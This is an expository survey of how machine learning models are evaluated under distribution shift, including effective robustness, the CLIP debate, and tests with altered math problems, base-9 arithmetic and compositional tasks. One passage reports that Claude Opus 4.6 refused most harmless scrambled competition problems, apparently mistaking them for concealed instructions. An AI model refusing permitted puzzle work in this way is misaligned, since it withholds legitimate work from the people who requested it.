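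The new scores also followed the old ones closely. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this regularity to measure robustness. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and defined $\beta$ by a line through the 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without any special robustness technique.

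A straight line in plain percentages can't hold everywhere. The line in the example above predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 22%. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the line after a logit transformation, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\operatorname{logit}(x) + b.$$

By this measure, most techniques for making models robust did not help on natural shifts, meaning those in unmodified photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it did not always help. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of +1.5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23 points.

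Taori and colleagues also warned against using effective robustness alone. Models trained to withstand adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test with video frames. Yet those built on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than without adversarial training. Their ID accuracy had fallen so far that even a poor OOD score was higher than the score predicted from it. Taori and colleagues call this change in OOD accuracy "relative robustness", a term easily confused with the relative drop.

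In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then tested how general the linear relation was, using more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, which is similar to the logit, the fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.995 for three of the alternative test sets for CIFAR-10. The $R^2$ was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where they scored each model on its worst region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

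This regularity is surprising, because bounds based on the distance between distributions allow two models with the same ID accuracy to differ widely under the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that how often two models agree on ID data also predicts how often they agree on OOD data. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so testers can use it on unlabelled shifted data to check whether accuracies are likely to follow a line.

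### When the relation fails

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, whose linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.536. Effective robustness there depends heavily on which models serve as the reference.

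The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their seed, which fixes the random choices in training. They retrained the last layer of each network for 1 to 10 passes through the data. Within most of the networks, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was faint because the ID differences were small. It became obvious when they added models trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These models covered a wider range of accuracies.

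They also showed how an earlier study could have missed this. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as if OOD accuracy varied while ID accuracy stayed fixed. They found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five further datasets. When the correlation is inverse, a developer who chooses the version with the best ID score will systematically discard the versions that perform best under the shift.

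Accuracy on two distributions can be inversely related when a shortcut helps on one and misleads on the other, because the models that rely on it most score highest on the first and lowest on the second. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that memorising wrongly labelled training examples can also cause this. The features that matter for the task cannot explain a wrong label, so the model has to use irrelevant features to fit it. These do little harm on ID data but can lower the model's accuracy when they shift.

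Their theorem makes this precise for a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the classifier gives weight to $m$ irrelevant features, each with a weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift adds an independent random amount, with spread $\sigma$, to each of these features and on average pushes the total towards "no", with a strength $\gamma$ per unit of weight. If no "yes" example has a total above $C$, and $C$ is at most $m\tau\gamma$, then the shift turns each correct "yes" into an error with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

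$$\Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

When $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = C = 1$, the guaranteed error rate is 12% with 25 irrelevant features and 89% with 50. In simulations of such classifiers, enlarging a training set that contained some wrong labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifiers had more wrong labels to memorise.

Experiments on real images support the account, though under harsh conditions. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to the region and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised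 the errors. Ordinary datasets have far fewer wrong labels, so these experiments show how the correlation can reverse but give little evidence of how often it does.

### The dispute over CLIP

Effective robustness attracted wide attention because of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images and accompanying text from the web, and it classifies a photograph by picking the description that fits best, without further training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that the model reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted tests by up to 75%. On the rebuilt test of Recht and colleagues, CLIP lost 6 points, half the 12 that most ImageNet models lost.

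In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning from language made CLIP so robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with the usual class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, so language did not explain the robustness. The amount of training data could not explain it either, since earlier work had shown that changing the amount moves models along the line. The team concluded that CLIP was robust because its training distribution was more varied.

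A model trained on varied data may do well on an OOD test because it has learned to handle unfamiliar images, or because its training data included those images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examines LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard OOD test, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of drawings with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. The researchers then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of its success.

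*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) was less favourable to CLIP, concluding that it does well on drawings and other renditions largely because its training data include such images. The two findings are compatible, because removing the nearest neighbours of particular test drawings can leave many other drawings from which a model can learn what drawings look like.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that this measurement is flawed when it compares models trained on different data. ImageNet is the ID test for models trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million images with text. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models appeared more robust. Replacing it with accuracy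 on a YFCC test made the ImageNet models appear more robust. Each group had low accuracy on the test drawn from the other's training data, so the line predicted low OOD accuracy for it, which was easy to exceed.

Their remedy was to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each training source:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

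The average effective robustness of the CLIP models trained on LAION data fell from +5.96 points to zero. For ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, toys and other renditions, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982. For larger CLIP models that others had trained and that were not used in the fit, the average fell from +22.59 to +1.30, though +7.49 remained on ImageNet-R.

CLIP still classifies drawings far better than an ImageNet model does, and that may be all a user cares about. But most of the evidence suggests that this advantage comes from CLIP's training data, which includes some of the kinds of image that count as a shift for ImageNet models. The average also hides differences between kinds of shift. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found CLIP models more robust than other ImageNet models on six of ten visual factors, but less robust to unusual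 poses and partial views.

### Language models

Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out most commercial language models. NLP researchers therefore usually fine-tune a model on one dataset, treat that dataset as the ID source, and test on others. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that earlier tests of this kind used shifts that were too mild. Their benchmark suite, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OOD accuracy and the ID–OOD gap on BOSS among the field's measures, alongside accuracy on reasoning problems with altered structure.

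Yuan and colleagues found three typical relations between ID and OOD performance rather than a single linear one. The ranking of methods also depended on the distribution. With enough ID data, small fine-tuned models clearly beat large language models on ID examples, but large models given only a few examples in the prompt did better on OOD ones.

Other evidence on language is mixed. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations in other researchers' published results on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For question answering, where the shifts were milder, the correlation was positive. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) used computer code as OOD text and found that a model's ID loss predicted its OOD performance better than geometric properties of its internal representations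 did. This is broadly consistent with the linear relation, but it concerns loss on one kind of text, not accuracy on tasks.

### Whether one OOD result predicts another

All these studies compare ID performance with OOD performance. Researchers who report a good score on one OOD test usually hope that it predicts performance under other shifts too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using eight natural language inference datasets. They fine-tuned models on one of two large datasets, SNLI (based on image captions) or MNLI (ten genres of speech and writing), and tested them on the other seven. They removed sentence pairs labelled "neutral", so every question had a yes-or-no answer and guessing would score 50%.

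The models came from two openly available families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). Each model received at most 128 training examples. The largest model in each family had the following average accuracies over three runs with 128 examples from SNLI.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
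| RTE (general inference) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS (cases where simple rules of thumb fail) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (items people wrote to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (scrambled wording) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT's ID–OOD gap is 10 points with MNLI and 46 points with PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the dataset, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

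Scores on two OOD tests may still rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at several checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each OOD test $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and took the residual at each checkpoint $t$:

$$e_t^d = s_t^{\mathrm{OOD}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}).$$

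This has the same form as effective robustness, except that the reference is the same model at other points in its training. If the curves predict 70% on one test and 60% on another, and the model scores 73% and 58%, the residuals are +3 and −2. The partial correlation between two OOD tests is the correlation between their residuals across checkpoints:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \operatorname{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

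A positive value means that when the model does unexpectedly well on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

The partial correlations followed no consistent pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not show stronger correlations, and switching the fine-tuning data between SNLI and MNLI made no systematic difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several OOD tests before claiming that a model generalises.

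The accuracy table supports that advice more directly than the correlations do. A partial correlation within one fine-tuning run shows whether unexpected gains on two tests come at the same checkpoints. It does not show whether a finished model that is more robust than another on one test is also more robust on a second test. When a model scores near chance, as OPT does on PAWS, changes in its accuracy are mostly noise and should not correlate with anything. Accuracy also varied a great deal between runs. OLMo2 32B, fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of 24.8 points across three runs.

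The study covers a single task and no model above 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for other tasks or much larger models. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. Most of these checks were inconclusive, though they suggest the models had not memorised the tests outright.

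## Testing with altered versions of known problems

The datasets in Boglioni and colleagues' study differ in subject, style and difficulty, so a lower score on one could have many causes. A variant test is more controlled because the tester alters a known problem by a stated rule and compares a model's answers to the two versions. If the model fails after a change that should not matter, its earlier success may have depended on something other than working out the answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how the tester made the variants and scored the answers.

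### How testers make variants

Some rules for altering a problem leave the correct answer unchanged, so the tester can reuse the original answer key. When a rule changes the answer, the tester needs a way to recompute it, usually a template. An annotator creates the template by replacing the names and numbers in a problem with variables, then adding conditions on their values and a formula for the answer.

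Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? If $f$ and $s$ are the numbers for Friday and Saturday, the answer is $3f + s$, which is 190 here. There are four main ways to alter such a problem.

| What changes | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or names | Mara picks plums instead, in the same numbers | 190 |
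| Numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday and 47 on Saturday | 140 |
| Irrelevant addition | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 |
| Convention | All numbers, including the answer, are in base 9 | 212 |

In base 9, "44" means four nines and four ones, or 40, and "212" means 173.

Changing a name in a school problem, or replacing a number with another from the original range, still leaves an ordinary school problem. Changing a convention alters the problem more, and testers state the new convention in the prompt to avoid a concept shift.

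The comparison works best when the tester looks at each pair of problems as well as the two averages. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 pairs of school problems in which the second version had new names and numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in 5. If the changes made no difference, those 23 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Treating the two scores as separate samples would miss this effect, because the 1.3-point drop is less than twice its standard error of 0.7 points.

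Even the 1% figure is too confident. The pairs came from about 100 templates, so one awkward template can spoil several pairs at once.

### GSM-Symbolic

Kutakh's problems came from the best-known variant test, *GSM-Symbolic*. To build it, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems. Automated checks confirmed that each template gave the original answer with the original numbers. The researchers also read ten versions of every template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

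GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, from small downloadable ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to write out long working before answering. A harder test in the paper, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted are small.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well |
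|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference to the average score. Changing the numbers lowered it more and made scores vary more between test sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, because a new name would not affect a pupil who understood the mathematics. But any solver that gets 80.7% of problems right will score differently on different sets of 100. If the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.807 \times 0.193/100}$, or 3.9 points. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so their variation is evidence only that the model makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average.

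The drop from the original problems is also less certain than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it by treating a model's score on the 100 originals as exact, although for Phi-3-mini that score has a standard error of 3.6 points and the drop is only 4.3 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticises this choice and proposes a test that allows for error in both the original and variant scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions. Neither test compares each variant with its own source problem, which would be more sensitive.

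The paper also reports that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than on the typical variant set, and suggests contamination as a reason. But all 25 models were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than a typical draw from the templates, every model would tend to score higher on them. The variants do have somewhat larger numbers, with fewer one- and two-digit answers and more three-digit ones, which could make them harder. However, two of the models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

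Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. Gemma-7B scored 50% on the originals and its instruction-tuned version scored 33%, yet the two have identical averages and standard deviations on the variants. Gemma-7B's apparent loss of 24 points is therefore weak evidence of a real drop.

### The clause that changes nothing

The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, and sampling noise can't explain the drop. The paper's widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and is the result for Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. Against the fairer baseline, the set with new names and numbers but no extra clause, Phi-3-mini lost 63 points, GPT-4o lost 32 and o1-preview lost 15.

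In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match a problem to similar ones from training and turn each statement into an operation, because their training problems rarely contained irrelevant information.

Some of the problems can be read in more than one way, though. One is to work out how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer, $60, counts the donated items, but the o1 models left them out and got $39. A person might do the same, since the word "if" suggests that the donation matters. The mistake is clearer in a problem about what Liam should pay now for school supplies, which includes the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The right total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and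 answered $261.90. The average over the whole set doesn't show how many failures are of each kind.

If models failed only because they misjudged what the questioner wanted, examples should have helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight solved problems in the prompt, each showing that an irrelevant clause should be ignored. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another version, the eight examples repeated the test problem with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Most models still failed, although a few that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. Misreading the questioner's intent is therefore a poor explanation for the small models' failures, but the question remains open for stronger models.

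### New problems of the old kind

A model that has seen GSM8K in training should do worse on any problem it has not seen, altered or not. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty, to measure that effect alone. The two sets are meant to have the same distribution, so a lower score on GSM1k points to contamination or to tuning on GSM8K.

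Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and in several model families nearly every version showed a gap. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that contamination was one cause. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and even the worst-affected families could solve many of the new problems.

A careful copy of a dataset can accidentally be harder than the original, as happened with Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test. This objection is weaker here, because harder problems would probably have lowered the leading models' scores too.

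A set like GSM1k is a useful control for a variant test. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals, 85% on new problems of the same kind and 75% on altered ones. Familiarity with the originals can account for 5 of the 15 points lost, and the alteration for the other 10. Without the score on new problems, a tester couldn't separate these two effects. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 2,912 OOD problems from existing reasoning tasks and tested 16 language models. They concluded that most of the models were far from robust and that some test data had leaked into training, either of which could explain a drop in score from original to variant.

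### Arithmetic in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, tests models on "counterfactual tasks", which keep a problem's procedure but replace a familiar assumption, so memorised answers are of little use. In one task, a model adds two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of the usual base 10.

The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9. In base 9, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A model that answers 83 to the base 9 problem has probably added in base 10.

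A model that gets base-9 sums wrong could also have misunderstood what base 9 is. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check that asks for the number after a given one, such as 10 after 8 in base 9. If a model passes the check but gets the sums wrong, it has some grasp of the convention but can't apply it reliably. They chose the bases partly to keep the difficulty similar. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common in writing about computers, while 9 and 11 are rare, so comparing them also helps show whether accuracy depends on how often a convention appears in the training text.

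Across the tasks, the 2023 models did substantially worse under the new conventions than under the usual ones, but they kept some of their ability. Their performance fell between what would be expected of a model that had only memorised sums, which would have failed almost completely, and one with a fully general method of addition, which would have lost little.

### Simple problems and superficial cues

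Models of the same period also made mistakes on very simple problems with no unusual convention. In the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem, Alice has given numbers of brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. Variations, such as different numbers of siblings, keep the problem's structure and difficulty.

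According to *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the preprint that introduced the problem, leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had low average success rates, and their success varied sharply between versions of the problem. Many models with high benchmark scores were almost never right. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs, a common remedy for unreliable answers, doesn't work here because the models' most common answer was wrong on the versions they handled badly.

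*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), the later journal version, added control problems of similar form, which ruled out trouble with reading the sentences or the numbers as the cause. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their results still varied a lot between versions of the problem. These models are older than the publication date suggests. The problem also contains one particular trap, the need to count Alice herself, so a failure on it doesn't show how many other simple problems would cause trouble.

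Sometimes a superficial change raises the score. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Generalization Stress Test, which changes the length of the answer options, the type of question or irrelevant nouns. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, scored 60% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. When only the length of the options changed, its score ranged from 36% to 89%. Models tended to prefer longer options, so length was a shortcut that could help or mislead them. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the type of question changed, but only 6 points across all three kinds of change. The 25-point drop is hard to interpret alone, because a new question type can also change the difficulty and the chance of guessing right.

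Typing errors are a more natural alteration. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90 of 100 GSM8K problems when prompted to reason step by step, but only 70 after the researchers added simulated typos, a drop far larger than sampling noise would explain. Without that prompt, it solved only 42 of the clean problems, so reasoning step by step greatly improved its accuracy, but typos still lowered it.

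### Newer models

People still often cite GSM-Symbolic's findings as though they described current systems, which prompted *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kutakh's result suggests that changes to names and numbers now affect models much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points, and flaws in the problems may explain some of its remaining errors.

In one source problem, for instance, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he has just bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now owns, so the total could be 200 or 240. Claude solved the original almost every time but failed on 9 of the 11 variants when it had to write code. On another problem, it gave nearly the same wrong answer in every version, whether it used words or code. Kutakh attributes this to a basic misunderstanding by the model, but an ambiguous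 question or a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern.

A more demanding test changes a problem's story but keeps its numbers. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite school maths problems so that, for example, a spreading infection became a spreading rumour. The calculation and answer were supposed to stay the same, so the original answer key could be reused. A program compared the numbers in the two versions, and two people reviewed every rewritten problem for quality and coherence.

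All 14 model configurations scored lower on the rewritten GSM8K problems, by 2.6 to 6.8 points. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort fell by 2.6 points, and GPT-5.1 fell by 4.5. Singh and colleagues also tested plain paraphrases for comparison. These lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.1 points but GPT-5.1's by 2.3, so about half of GPT-5.1's drop may have come from rewording alone. When the researchers rewrote problems that already had new names and numbers, GPT-5's score fell by 7.6 points.

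Their headline figure, an average drop of about 28%, needs more caution because it comes from the strictest setting of a filter that uses three other models to remove problems that may be too easy. This setting discards every variant on which the three models agree, so at least one of them got each remaining variant wrong. The original problems were not filtered this way.

Suppose a model solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and that 90% of both the originals and the variants are easy. It scores 96.1% on each set. If a filter removes the easy variants, the score on the variants falls to 70%, and the model appears to have lost 26 points even though altering the problems had no effect. The milder setting that produced the drops of 2.6 to 6.8 points removes fewer variants, but it may also inflate the drop somewhat.

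### Scrambled competition problems

The best models rarely fail on school problems, so newer variant tests use competition mathematics. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark (April 2026, since revised) applies 13 reversible changes to the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. The changes don't affect the right answer. One reverses the order of the words, another writes the text around the edge of a rectangle, and a third alternates the letters of two problems, only one of which the model has to solve. Two others give words new meanings. For 12 of the 13 changes, the prompt explains the change, and the model has to undo it and then solve the problem.

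Of the eight models, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. The open-weight models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, whose parameters anyone can download, lost 47% and 53%, even though both had done well on the unaltered problems.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most prompts that involved rearranged symbols. The benchmark's designers suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, although they didn't test this. A refusal is a failure for someone who wants an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

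Much of the open-weight models' drop in accuracy seems to come from difficulty reading the text. One change runs the text through a grid in alternating directions, left to right and then right to left. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16% with this change. When the same text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both versions, so the extra drop must come from recovering the problem. Changes that break words into single characters, and so into unusual tokens, were especially damaging. The benchmark's designers conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning depends too heavily on standard formatting. The results show that these models often can't get from scrambled text to an answer, but not that they reason badly once they have restored the problem.

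Long outputs also complicate scoring. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right. The designers describe such outputs as unproductive loops. If a test caps output length, a run that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as an error, whether the model was looping or still making progress. Reporting how many runs hit the cap would let readers judge how much it affected the scores.

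The small drops in GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are good evidence that their AIME results don't depend on seeing the problems in their usual form, but weaker evidence of how the models handle everyday changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that the benchmark uses ciphers and reversals in place of natural variation, and applies each at only one strength. A model that restores the original text exactly may also recognise a problem it has memorised, so these changes do little to rule out contamination. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the results describe the models of early 2026.

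Templates with new numbers would address contamination more directly. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are writing them for olympiad problems as part of a competition to predict from a model's internal workings whether its success is robust. In their early results, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after it was rephrased, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. These are chosen examples, not averages. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, Gemini was right six times on the original and three times on the version with typos, a difference that chance could easily produce.

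Their published template also shows how hard it is to keep the answer key right. The problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is a certain length written as a fraction in lowest terms. With sides $BC = 100$, $CA = 110$ and $AB = 30$, which satisfy the template's stated conditions, the length is 48,000/3,263 and the right answer is 51,263. But the program that computes the key only considers denominators below 1,000, so it returns a different number. Unless the organisers restrict the inputs further, they would mark the right answer to this variant as wrong.

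## Testing longer problems and new combinations of known steps

Most variant tests keep the steps of the solution the same, but testers can also change them. Changing the steps can test compositional generalisation, which is solving new combinations of parts or steps that each appeared in training, or length generalisation, which is solving problems longer than any in training.

Tests on longer problems and new combinations of known steps are meant to distinguish a learned procedure from memorised cases. A person who can add two-digit numbers by carrying can also add twenty-digit numbers without another lesson, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Memorised cases don't cover that many problems, because $k$ operations make $k^T$ procedures of $T$ steps, so ten operations give 100,000 five-step procedures. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues on these grounds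 that a general system has to learn basic skills and how to combine them, since nobody can train it on every combination.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes here, because a solver can know a procedure and still slip while carrying it out.

### SCAN

Later tests of this kind are modelled on SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni (2017) built from an artificial language in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network has to translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation, and the researchers could choose which commands to withhold from training.

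"Generalization without Systematicity" (Lake and Baroni, 2018) tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on translating commands into sequences of actions. When a random 20% of the commands were withheld from training, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. When the networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In another test, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network correctly translated 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

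Applying the same rule to "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. Other commands, such as "walk left", also produce the left-turn action, so that action had appeared in context during training. Two splits made by the same rule can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but only from examples. With 8 such commands in training, they scored 38.3% on the rest. The score rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Lake and Baroni suspect that people would need no such examples, though they didn't test this.

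Later work qualified the result. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was designed to test, and that models that do well on it may do badly on the reverse task of turning actions into commands. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why an algorithm from 2019 does generalise on the "jump" split. The failure was therefore real but specific to particular networks and training methods.

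### Rotating and shifting letters

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues built a similar test for language models to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their environment, DataAlchemy, consists of operations on strings of letters. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on these strings, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

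One operation is a rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and continues from A after Z. If A is 0 and Z is 25, a letter numbered $a$ becomes

$$(a + 13) \bmod 26.$$

One operation moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. If the letters are numbered from A = 0, P is number 15, and $15 + 13 = 28$, which is 2 after subtracting 26, so P becomes C. Applied to every letter, this operation turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other operation is a cyclic shift, which moves the first letter to the end and turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem names two operations to apply in order.

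| Operations | Intermediate step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, then rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Rotate twice | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Shift twice | PPLEA | PLEAP |

Zhao and colleagues withheld some of these combinations from training and scored the written steps and the answer together on three metrics. Exact match requires every symbol to be right. Edit distance measures how much of the output would need changing, so a perfect output scores 0. BLEU measures how many short runs of symbols match the right output, and a perfect match scores 1.

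| What the training data covered | Exact match | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested combination itself | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Both operations, but not this combination | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Only part of the tested combination | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| None of the tested operations | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

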